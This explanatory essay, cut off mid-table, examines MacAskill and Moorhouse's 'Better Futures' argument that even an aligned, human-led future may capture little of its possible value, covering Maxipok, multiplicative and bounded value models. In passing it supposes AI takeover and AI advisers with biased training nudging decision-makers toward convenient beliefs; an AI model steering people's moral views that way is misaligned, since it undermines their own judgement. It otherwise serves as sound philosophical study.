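# Would an aligned, human-led future still lose most of its possible value, and does it matter which humans lead it?

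## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI system is aligned when it does what the people who control it intend, whether or not their aims are good. Much of the worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, is that alignment will fail and an AI with its own aims will take control. Suppose alignment succeeds, and a person, company, state or coalition controls the first superintelligent AI. The claim is that the future they build would probably hold only a small share of the value humanity could have achieved, even if it were rich, peaceful and free of obvious disaster. If so, it may matter a great deal which humans lead.

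MacAskill (2025) gave the claim its present form in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organization Forethought. He wrote two of the main essays with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. They argued that people who care about the very long-term future too often treat humanity's survival as nearly the whole task.

### From astronomical waste to better futures

The habit goes back to a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates what humanity loses by being slow to settle space. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power of each and dividing by the needs of one mind gives a loss of about 10³⁸ human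 lives for every century of delay, or some 10²⁹ a second. If minds can't run on computers, the loss is smaller, but with ten billion biological humans around each star it is still over ten trillion lives a second.

This looks like an argument for speed, and Bostrom turned it into an argument for safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody could realistically bring settlement forward or push it back by more than years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years. So cutting the risk of never settling space by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and for a standard utilitarian, he concluded, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". By existential risk he meant extinction, but also anything that would ruin humanity's prospects permanently and drastically. (According to the entry *Astronomical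 waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, later writers mostly use his phrase for the cost of expansion that fails or goes badly, where he meant the cost of delay.)

Bostrom's calculation requires future lives only to be worth living, and he thought any civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably achieve that. This is enough for weighing survival against delay. But a civilization could meet that standard with lives a tenth as good as they might have been, or with a tenth as many lives, and by the same arithmetic the loss would also be astronomical.

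Bostrom later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The main defense that MacAskill and Assadi (2026) found for this rule, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, is an assumption they call Dichotomy: almost every possible future has either close to no value or very high value, and no one can bring about a future in between. Bostrom had similarly written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would drift toward the best track over time.

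If futures vary by degree, survival stops being a good stand-in for value. Write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ has a total effect of

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The left-hand term is the gain from better odds of survival, and the right-hand term is the gain from a better future after survival. MacAskill and Assadi imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government against terrorists armed with bioweapons. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilization at all later times by 5%. With K set at 1, the survival term is +0.01 and the future-value term is −0.05, so forming the world government is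 a net loss of 0.04, even though it is the right choice under Maxipok.

A commenter on the forum summary of *Against Maxipok* objected that most of the permanent mistakes worth worrying about would leave less than 10% of the attainable value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. That is a fair point, given how broadly Bostrom defined the term, but it changes what the problem is called more than how large it is. Anyone who accepts it should count bad values and bad rulers as existential risks, and would then have the same reason to care who leads.

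### Measuring the value of a future

A claim about losing "most of the value" needs a scale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This is a demanding standard, but an even better future could score above 1. A near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

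The value of every other future is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is as good as a lottery that gives eutopia, a best feasible future, with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of eutopia and a 70% chance of extinction. A future is worth less than half of eutopia if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than having that future for certain.

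The method applies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility to how good prospects are impartially, rather than to what an individual prefers. It covers only moral views that obey the theory's axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Many reasonable people would deny this and hold that some futures are incomparable. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that completeness is a substantial assumption, and leave for later work how much their conclusions would change without it.

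A future can score low on this scale and still be splendid, which is part of why the claim is hard to believe. If the claim is right, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to the guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful, and that Moorhouse and MacAskill agree would be wonderful in absolute terms. They do not find this obvious themselves. MacAskill and Assadi report a similar intuition about common-sense utopia, an imagined society of a hundred billion free and happy people. The intuition is that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than having that society for certain. Intuitions about gambles therefore count against the claim, or at least against its more extreme versions, and the arguments for a narrow target have to be strong enough to outweigh them.

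Someone might prefer the 60–40 lottery to a guaranteed pleasant future and still think it gravely wrong to impose a 40% chance of extinction on everybody else. MacAskill says more generally that his argument is about which outcomes are good, and that other moral considerations bear on what people may do to bring them about. He also doesn't presuppose moral realism, which he defines as the view that there are objective facts about value, independent of what anyone thinks. A reader who rejects realism can take his phrase the "correct" moral view to mean the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection.

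### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill describes the long-term future using two quantities. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, as a share of the value of a best feasible future. He and the economist Philip Trammell approximate the expected value of the future as Surviving multiplied by Flourishing in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series.

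They count a future as "near-zero" if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where a best feasible future is 100%. Any future outside that range counts as Surviving, which is a low bar. A future full of suffering counts because its value is far below zero, and it therefore lowers Flourishing. Some AI takeovers also count, which is one reason not to equate Surviving with successful alignment.

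The basic case for attending to Flourishing is a short calculation. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, figures MacAskill describes as close to his own views, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain while Flourishing stayed at 10% would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making Flourishing perfect while survival stayed at 80% would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

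The ratio equals the odds of surviving (here 4 to 1) multiplied by the odds against full value (here 9 to 1), and so it swings widely as the inputs move. MacAskill and Trammell give several pairs of inputs, which produce these results:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
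| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

All these inputs are illustrative. MacAskill does not argue for a figure for Surviving and instead points readers to surveys and forecasts, while the low figure for Flourishing depends on the philosophical arguments in the rest of the series. A reader who keeps Surviving at 80% but expects the future after survival to be half as good as the best gets a ratio of 4 instead of 36, and the ratio drops below 2 only if she also puts Surviving under about 67%. The ratio also changes if the comparison is between single percentage points, since at 80% and 10% an extra point of Flourishing is worth 8 times as much as an extra point of Surviving. Both ratios measure the size of a problem. They don't measure how easily anyone could solve it, and MacAskill regards that question as the weakest part of his case.

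Multiplying average Surviving by average Flourishing can also mislead when the two are correlated. Suppose, as MacAskill and Trammell do, that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Flourishing then averages 10% and Surviving 80%, as before. If someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that she is in the badly run world, because catastrophe is much more likely there. Her estimate of Flourishing should therefore fall from 10% to 1.9%, which makes averting the catastrophe worth about a fifth of what it seemed. MacAskill and Trammell also describe a way the correlation could run in the opposite direction. If computation can be far more efficient than anyone now knows, AI is more dangerous, but the future could also be much better if we survive.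 They think this effect is weaker, but call the matter debatable.

The average also hides how much value varies between futures led by different human actors. Suppose five actors are equally likely to control the first superintelligent AI. If each would build a future worth 0.10, Flourishing is 10% and the future is worth the same whoever wins. If one would build a future worth 0.46 and the other four would build futures worth 0.01, Flourishing is still 10%, but the future is worth 46 times as much if the first actor wins. Low Flourishing therefore shows how much human-led futures lose on average, but showing that they differ takes further argument.

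### When the human winner matters

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, if the crew can navigate and are heading the right way, and if they can send out smaller boats so that not everyone aboard has to arrive.

Whether it matters which humans lead depends partly on how narrow the range of very good futures is. If the range is wide, most human actors who avoid catastrophe would reach a very good future without trying, so there would be little to gain from preferring one to another. If it is narrow, someone has to aim for it, and the choice of leader may matter. That choice would still make little difference if almost anyone with great power and good advice would, after enough reflection, come to want what is best. It would also make little difference if nobody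 would, because all the candidates would fall short. The choice matters most if some candidates would aim for the best future and others would not.

Even then, bargaining might recover much of the lost value. People who want different things can trade, so a minority that aims at the best outcome could get a good part of it by giving up what it values less. In that case, the winner's own values would matter less than whether the winner leaves others anything to bargain with.

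How long the winner's values last also matters. A ruler whose institutions collapse after a few generations may have little effect on a future that lasts billions of years. MacAskill and Assadi consider a dictator whose global regime never fell. The resulting society could be anywhere from the worst attainable to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

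## How a single moral error can cost most of the value

Someone who thinks a wide range of futures would be very good can point to common-sense utopia, a society Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine in which a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and choose among many groups and cultures. Science and technology advance without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

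"Easygoing liberalism" is their name for the view that a society like this would be at least mostly great. An easygoing liberal cares most that people get to live the lives they want and doesn't much mind what they choose, so she thinks wealth and freedom are nearly enough. She can still think the present world is terrible. Someone with chronic pain but a good career and good friends may rate her life as poor today, and reasonably believe that a cure would bring it close to ideal. In the same way, ending poverty and oppression might bring the world close to ideal.

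Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank by birth. Often these arrangements weren't obviously wrong, even to their victims. They argue that people with very different moral outlooks should also see today's world as a catastrophe, in the sense that it has lost a large part of the value it could have had. For opponents of abortion, the catastrophe is more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. For cosmopolitans, it includes the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases. Tens of billions of farmed animals also live in misery every year, and their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

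This is good evidence that people can live among grave wrongs without seeing them. But slavery is a denial of freedom and child mortality is largely due to poverty, and common-sense utopia has neither problem and little animal suffering. To persuade an easygoing liberal, Moorhouse and MacAskill need to identify flaws that would persist among free, rich and contented people.

### Four errors its inhabitants might never notice

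Population size is the clearest example. On the total view in population ethics, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a civilization in one solar system. If a common-sense utopia stayed in one solar system, its inhabitants would have little reason to notice the loss, because extra people elsewhere wouldn't make them better off.

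On a critical-level view, by contrast, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and it subtracts value to the extent that it falls short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same resources could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each. On the total view, the small population is worth 10 trillion and the large one 200 trillion, so choosing the small one loses 95% of the value. If the critical level is 5, the small population is worth 9.5 trillion and the large one is worth −300 trillion, which is worse than having nobody at all. Similarly, a future full of happy digital minds that run for one short task and then stop could be excellent on the total view but worse than extinction on a critical-level view, because no life lasts long enough to reach the critical level.

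Digital minds might also come to far outnumber biological people. If humans own them as they own software now, these minds might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they rarely suffer. Switching them off or heavily altering them would also cause death on an enormous scale, which would be a further loss if death is bad in itself. And owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if the being enjoys its life and wants to do its work.

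Someone persuaded by this might give digital minds full rights, including the vote. But their numbers could grow much faster than the human population, so they would soon hold most of the votes and control most of society. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important could see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. Protecting digital minds without giving them the vote avoids both extremes, though some people would consider that inequality unjust in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that decision-makers may drift into convenient beliefs, such as that digital minds are mere tools, and that AI advisers with biased training could encourage those beliefs.

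Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only the quality of conscious experience counts. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and others think wellbeing is getting what one wants. The dispute does little harm today, because money, education and health usually make people better off according to all of these theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points but diverge everywhere else.

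A civilization able to design new kinds of minds would move beyond the cases where moral theories agree. It might fill its territory with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth, and an objective-list theorist could regard that future as almost worthless. Or it might create people whose lives are full of striving, achievement and friendship. Like the happiness machines, these people would have no cause to complain, but a hedonist could regard their lives as a tremendous waste of resources that might have supported far more bliss.

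The allocation of resources in space may be the hardest of these choices to undo. The first wave of settlement could capture nearly everything humanity will ever be able to reach, partly because a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. If resources went to whoever claimed them first, most might go to the few people most willing and able to grab them. Giving everyone alive an equal share would prevent that, but if people had little opportunity to trade their shares, much would go to owners who have no use for it, squander it or use it to do harm.

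Another question is whether to settle other stars at all. From some environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve. For anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock, the preserve would lose most of the possible value. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if only half of the resources in space go to the best use and half of all future value is lost as a result, the expected loss is at least as large as from a 50% chance of extinction.

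A decent compromise may still be possible when two extremes clash, and Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that there is often no safe option. Hedonists and objective-list theorists could divide the available resources evenly, and each side would get about half of what it wanted, roughly the threshold for a mostly-great future. This works because each side regards the other's half as merely wasted, so it fails when one side considers the other's half harmful. In the population example, an even split achieves slightly more than half of the best result on the total view, but is still far worse than extinction on the critical-level view. The same goes for someone who opposes settlement because it would spread suffering.

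Moorhouse and MacAskill list more possible errors. A liberal society might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill the universe with identical excellent lives, which would be a mistake if diversity matters. It might allow some suffering out of respect for autonomy, giving that suffering far too little weight.

It might also discount the future. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that in 2100 people can improve the next year by some amount, but doing so makes every year from 2300 onward worse by half that amount, for a million years. Someone who discounts value by 2% a year would accept the trade, although the total loss is about 500,000 times the gain. However, a society that becomes paranoid about moral mistakes may stifle the openness it needs to correct them.

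### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one error could ruin a future that goes well in every other way. A long list of possible errors wouldn't show this by itself. On total utilitarianism, for example, the value of a population is its size multiplied by its average wellbeing, so even a vast civilization is worth almost nothing if it consists of a kind of being with almost no wellbeing. On other views, the factors might be happiness, autonomy and diversity.

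They illustrate the idea with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average value of the future is 0.5ᴺ. With five factors, the average is 0.031 and the 75th percentile is 0.034, so even a future better than three quarters of the alternatives is worth very little. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48.

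In this model, about 1.5% of draws are mostly-great futures, meaning they reach at least half of that 0.48 (this reference's arithmetic). Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future here, instead of their usual 99.99th. Using the 99.99th would raise the top value to 0.64, and about 0.6% of draws would reach half of it (also this reference's arithmetic).

Their evidence that value behaves this way comes from analogies. Wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many causes multiplied together, and people who score well on every cause end up hundreds of times richer than people who score well on most. But money is a means to other things, and how people accumulate it is weak evidence about how the parts of a good future combine. Their other analogy is a person with good relationships, money and physical health who suffers from severe depression. Her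 wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to the best. This is believable, and it suggests that one bad factor can spoil several good ones. But if her score on mental health were close to zero, multiplying the factors would make her life worth almost nothing, and the example doesn't support that.

The number of factors is also uncertain. The list of errors combines objections from people with many different moral views, but the model has to describe value on whichever view is correct. A hedonist doesn't object to owning digital minds as such, so she would count it as a factor only if it affected how those minds feel. Any single view may therefore have fewer factors than the list has entries. Each extra factor halves the average, so counting one issue as two would wrongly halve the estimated value of the future.

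### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Every version has five factors, and the best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile of that version. In the rows with higher average scores, each factor is the highest of four or nine random draws between 0 and 1. The percentages are this report's own calculations.

| Version of the model | Average value, as a share of the best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
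|---|---|---|
| Original: independent, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| All factors perfectly correlated | 17% | 13% |
| Floor: no factor below 0.5 | 29% | 8% |
| Average score of 0.8 on each factor | 37% | 22% |
| Average score of 0.9 on each factor | 62% | 80% |
| Scores added instead of multiplied | 55% | 62% |

Mostly-great futures remain uncommon if the scores are correlated or have a floor. They become the norm if the scores are added rather than multiplied, or if society usually does very well on each issue. Their share rises steeply as the average score goes from 0.8 to 0.9, so the result depends heavily on that average, which nobody has measured. Even an average of 0.9 is enough only when there are few factors. With twenty, the average product falls to 0.12.

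A flat spread from 0 to 1 amounts to assuming that society handles each issue no better than chance. This suits Moorhouse and MacAskill's question of how a future would turn out if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about what is best. An easygoing liberal could reply that free people with good information beat chance on at least some of these issues without any such effort. For example, they have strong reasons to find out what makes their own lives go well, though much weaker reasons to get the population size right, or the treatment of beings who can't vote.

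Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the series, points out that the expected value of the future is higher when the factors are correlated, even if the average score on each factor stays the same. With five factors, the essay puts the average product at 1/6 if they are perfectly correlated and 1/32 if they are independent. One decision-maker who gets everything right or everything wrong could therefore be better on average than many who each get some things right. The essay calls this argument intriguing but urges caution, because centralized power has a terrible record.

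Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on digital minds, raised a harder problem in an August 2025 comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a forum summary of the essay. He argued that if value is extremely fragile, society will get many other factors wrong whatever anyone fixes, and the future will still be an extreme failure. Making such a future ten times better may be easy, but going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible future's value achieves very little. There is far more to gain in worlds where society would get things right unless some disaster, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship, prevented it.

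MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were 100 factors, but might not be if there were five. In the original model, perfecting one factor always doubles the average value. With five factors, the average rises from 0.031 to 0.063, while with a hundred it remains practically zero. MacAskill also suggested working on worlds where society has already got everything right except one thing, or improving all the factors together. Raising all five average scores from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an average value of 0.078, compared with 0.063 from perfecting one factor and leaving the rest alone. In this model, a future loses more value when value is more fragile, and fixing one thing then recovers less of it.

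The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, because positive scores can't multiply to a negative number. Several of the errors above could produce such a future. Answering questions about the series in April 2026, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill had left negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely or safe to ignore (*Better Futures Discussion Thread*, part of Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week*, 2026, on the Effective Altruism Forum).

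### A small share of an enormous amount

A future that achieves only a tiny share of the possible value could still be wildly better than today, and all of its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. The numbers can seem wrong because a ten-thousandth of the best future sounds barren to many people, and common-sense utopia is plainly not barren. Moorhouse conceded in the thread that measuring futures as fractions of the best has a "missing mood", but he thinks a small fraction shouldn't be taken to mean hollow or neutral. Our own world, even with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve a similarly tiny share.

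This answers the charge of barrenness but doesn't address the intuition about gambles. Someone who finds common-sense utopia wonderful can agree with everything Moorhouse says and still refuse to trade that utopia for a 1-in-10,000 chance of the best future. To change her mind, he would have to show that the gap in value between the best future and common-sense utopia is several thousand times the gap between common-sense utopia and extinction.

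Another participant in the thread accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether anyone should aim at it. He prefers to picture society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and would improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better ones. He argued that if both strategies will probably miss the island, his at least brings improvements along the way. His objection doesn't change the size of the loss, but it is a reason not to neglect ordinary progress just because the score is low.

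Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a near-ideal future seems so close because our expectations work like a treadmill. People often believe that one particular thing would make their lives nearly perfect. Once they get it, they agree that life is better but still see vast room for improvement. Societies may judge utopia in the same way, so that each attainable future looks almost ideal until people have lived in it for a while. As Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge, the comparison misleadingly suggests that people will always feel what is missing. The inhabitants of a mediocre future might not, especially if they had engineered themselves or their children to be satisfied with it.

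The treadmill gives some reason to distrust both the feeling that utopia is within reach and the later feeling that much is still missing, since the same habit of mind produces them. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that judgments about the value of the future are especially prone to bias when neither experience nor theory constrains them, and that these examples don't rule out a moral view on which eutopia is easy to reach.

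## Which theories of value make the target narrow

Examples of moral error can't show how many moral views make eutopia easy to reach, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also sort theories of value into types. They call a theory easygoing if many likely futures would be mostly great by its standards, and fussy if very few would. For each type, they ask how the greatest attainable value grows as a civilization controls more resources, and what a mostly-great future would then require.

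### The test and its assumptions

A theory of value is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future is below about 1%, assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to promote the best outcomes *de dicto*, which means wanting what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who wants a galaxy full of cathedrals because she is sure that cathedrals are best has a more specific aim, so she doesn't count. The 1% threshold is illustrative, and many theories could fall between fussy and easygoing. By this test, the product model with five factors is fussy in its original form and easygoing if society averages 0.9 on every factor.

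The test leaves out deliberate effort, so the future could still be near-best under a fussy theory if enough people aim for that outcome.

The test also needs numbers for the value of futures, which come from the axioms of expected utility. Besides completeness, which rules out incomparable futures, there are three:

- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
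- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is identical.

Each of these excludes views that people hold. Continuity excludes the view that some suffering is so terrible that even the slightest risk of it is worse than extinction, however good the likely alternative. Independence excludes the view that when only one person can have a good, holding a fair lottery for it is better than simply giving it to someone. The framework also excludes views that reject the idea that one outcome can be impartially better than another.

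Giving up completeness might help an easygoing person most. She might think that a future rich in art and a future rich in friendship are both magnificent, and that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal. If many futures were like this, a wide range of them would be no worse than the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the philosopher Erik Carlson's result that some theories with incomparable outcomes still allow value to have a ratio scale.

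### Linear theories

A theory of value is linear if the greatest attainable value grows in proportion to the matter, energy and time available. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Linear theories are also separable, meaning that each large parcel of space and time in the future adds its own value, whatever the others contain.

About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use.

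On a linear theory, a future's score is the share of resources in use multiplied by how good the average use is compared with the best use, so scale alone isn't enough. A civilization would just reach 0.5, the threshold for a mostly-great future, by using half the galaxies perfectly or all of them half as well as possible. If it settled 80% of the galaxies, its average use would have to be at least 62.5% as good as the best. Since perfection is unlikely, a mostly-great future would in practice have to use nearly all resources nearly as well as possible.

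Both conditions depend on what a best feasible future is like. The benchmark for such a future is the 99.99th percentile of a ranking that includes futures in which people do aim for the best. If such efforts succeeded on a large scale in fewer than one future in 10,000, the benchmark would be lower and easier to approach. A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary raised the opposite possibility, that something important happens in the top 0.01% of futures. In that case some futures would score far above 1, and a score of 0.5 would be a small fraction of theirs.

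A civilization might meet the condition on scale without a moral purpose, because people who want resources for themselves have reason to settle other galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider widespread settlement feasible and even likely if humanity survives. So whether linear theories are fussy depends mainly on how much better the best uses of resources are than the likely ones.

### How unequal are the uses of resources?

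Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve, and a few of them can account for much of the total. Wealth, the size of cities, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern. The good that different global health programs do per dollar seems to follow it too.

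Like the earlier comparison to wealth, most of these cases concern things that people value as means to something else. One health program can be a thousand times more cost-effective than another because it prevents many more deaths, without any one life being a thousand times better than another. The argument about the far future requires such differences between things that are valuable in themselves.

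Experiences are the obvious candidate. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but they think the remarks show how intense experiences can get. They also think that minds less like ours might have much more intense ones.

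Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) proposed in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* that human pleasure and pain span at least two orders of magnitude. A scale from 0 to 10 usually implies that the most intense experience is at most ten times as intense as the mildest. They derived five predictions and tested two of them in a pilot survey of 97 adults, who compared their most intense pleasures and pains with their second most intense. More than half gave a ratio of at least two, and the researchers reported tentative support for their hypothesis.

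Taken literally, that is a very large gap. If the intensity of a person's experiences followed a power law, the chance that the top one was at least *r* times as intense as the runner-up would be *r*⁻ᵃ, where a smaller *a* means a fatter tail. A 50% chance of a ratio of two or more gives *a* = 1, a tail so fat that the distribution has no finite average. More likely, the answers are imprecise. "Twice as intense" is a natural way to describe any experience that clearly stands out, and people may exaggerate a favorite memory. Even a perfect measurement of intensity would leave out the resources required, since a more intense experience might need a larger brain or more energy.

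Moorhouse and MacAskill's better argument is about the number of possible ways to arrange resources. On a linear theory, there is presumably a single best way to use a given amount of resources, and a best possible future repeats it as many times as resources allow. The best arrangement might be a planet whose history spans an epoch, or a simple moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Shulman uses the word "hedonium" for the arrangement that produces the most pleasure from a given amount of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the vast majority of possible arrangements have practically no value.

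But a civilization wouldn't choose among those arrangements at random. Its members would want good lives for themselves, which rules out most of the worthless options. The argument holds only if the arrangements they would choose are less than half as good, per unit of resources, as the best. This seems likely even if the people are happy, because evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and it would be a coincidence if they produced at least half the value of the best use of the same energy.

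Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty strengthens their case. If the distribution of value might be fat-tailed, then the average over the possible distributions is fat-tailed too. This is mathematically right, but it gives less support to the claim that mostly-great futures are rare. Suppose someone splits her credence evenly between a fat-tailed distribution and one where all good uses of resources are about equally valuable. In the second case, a large, happy civilization might well be mostly great. Her uncertainty makes the potential gains large on average without bringing the probability of a mostly-great future under 1%.

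They also consider whether a utilitarian with enormous resources would value them linearly. She might try to produce infinite value, starting with the most promising methods, so that each additional galaxy improved her chances less than the last. Or she might seek deals with distant civilizations, or with beings who are simulating our world, and approach the best trading partners first. Returns would diminish in both cases, but the target would hardly be wider, because society would have to devote itself to a very unusual project.

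Some nonlinear theories also have no upper limit on value. On a superlinear theory, doubling resources more than doubles the attainable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill dismiss superlinear theories as even fussier and very implausible, because these theories imply that it is worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside sublinear theories without a limit, on which value keeps growing with resources but more and more slowly.

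### A limit on the value of the universe

On linear theories, a common-sense utopia around one star is worth about 10⁻²² as much as a future that uses all of the roughly 10²² reachable stars equally well. A 0.001% chance of that larger future, with extinction otherwise, would then be about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guaranteed utopia around one star, a conclusion many people find absurd.

One can avoid this by holding that value is bounded, meaning that no possible world could contain more than some fixed amount of it. The simplest version limits the value of the whole universe. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. If so, vast numbers of other civilizations very probably exist. Everything humanity could add would then cover only a short stretch of the curve relating goods to value, and a short stretch of a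 smooth curve is almost straight.

For example, suppose the value of a universe with *x* units of good is *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. If humanity is alone, 10 units are worth 0.91 and 20 units are worth 0.95, so the second ten add only about 0.04. But if other civilizations already contribute a million units, adding 20 is worth almost exactly twice as much as adding 10. The theory is then nearly linear over the range humanity can affect, which makes it fussy.

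Something similar happens to average utilitarianism, on which only a population's average welfare matters. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges to a critical-level theory whose critical level is the background's average welfare. If nobody else exists, two people with a welfare of 10 are better than ten people with a welfare of 8. But if each group is added to a background of three people with a welfare of 5, the ten people raise the average to 7.3, while the two raise it to only 7.0. With a large background, the ranking depends on each group's total welfare above 5, which is 30 for the ten people and 10 for the two. The number of people added therefore matters a great deal, even though average utilitarianism seems indifferent to it.

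Whether a bounded theory becomes nearly linear depends on the shape of the curve. On the function 1 − e^(−*x*/2), which also approaches 1, adding 20 units is worth only 0.7% more than adding 10, however much the other civilizations contribute, because a larger contribution from them shrinks the value of everything humanity can do by the same factor. So a theory that limits the value of the whole universe need not make the target narrow.

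The drawback is that the same curve falls steeply when things go badly. On a scale where the most good humanity could do is worth 1, a net harm of 20 units is worth about −22,000. A 1-in-20,000 chance of that harm would outweigh an otherwise certain eutopia. People drawn to bounded theories because they don't want tiny probabilities to dominate their decisions would have little reason to accept this.

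### A limit on humanity's own contribution

The limit can instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our part of the universe to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making theory, what we do inside our bubble is what matters, however many other bubbles there are. The limit must also be low enough for humanity to get reasonably close to it, or the theory will again be almost linear in practice.

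A low limit makes it easy to produce enough good things. Whether the theory is easygoing then depends on how it combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. A separate theory applies a bounded function to the total goods and to the total bads separately, then adds the results. A joint theory subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the function to the difference.

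Suppose that, on their own, *x* units of goods are worth *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/2) and *x* units of bads are worth −*f*(*x*). A future with *g* units of goods and *b* units of bads is then worth *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*) if we sum separately and, at least when goods outweigh bads, *f*(*g* − *b*) if we sum jointly. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future of 10 goods and 1 bad with a future of 5 goods and no bads. If we sum separately, the mixed future is worth 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 and the purely good one 0.92. If we sum jointly, the mixed future is worth *f*(9) = 0.99, more than the purely good one, which is still worth 0.92.

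| Goods | Bads | Separate | Joint |
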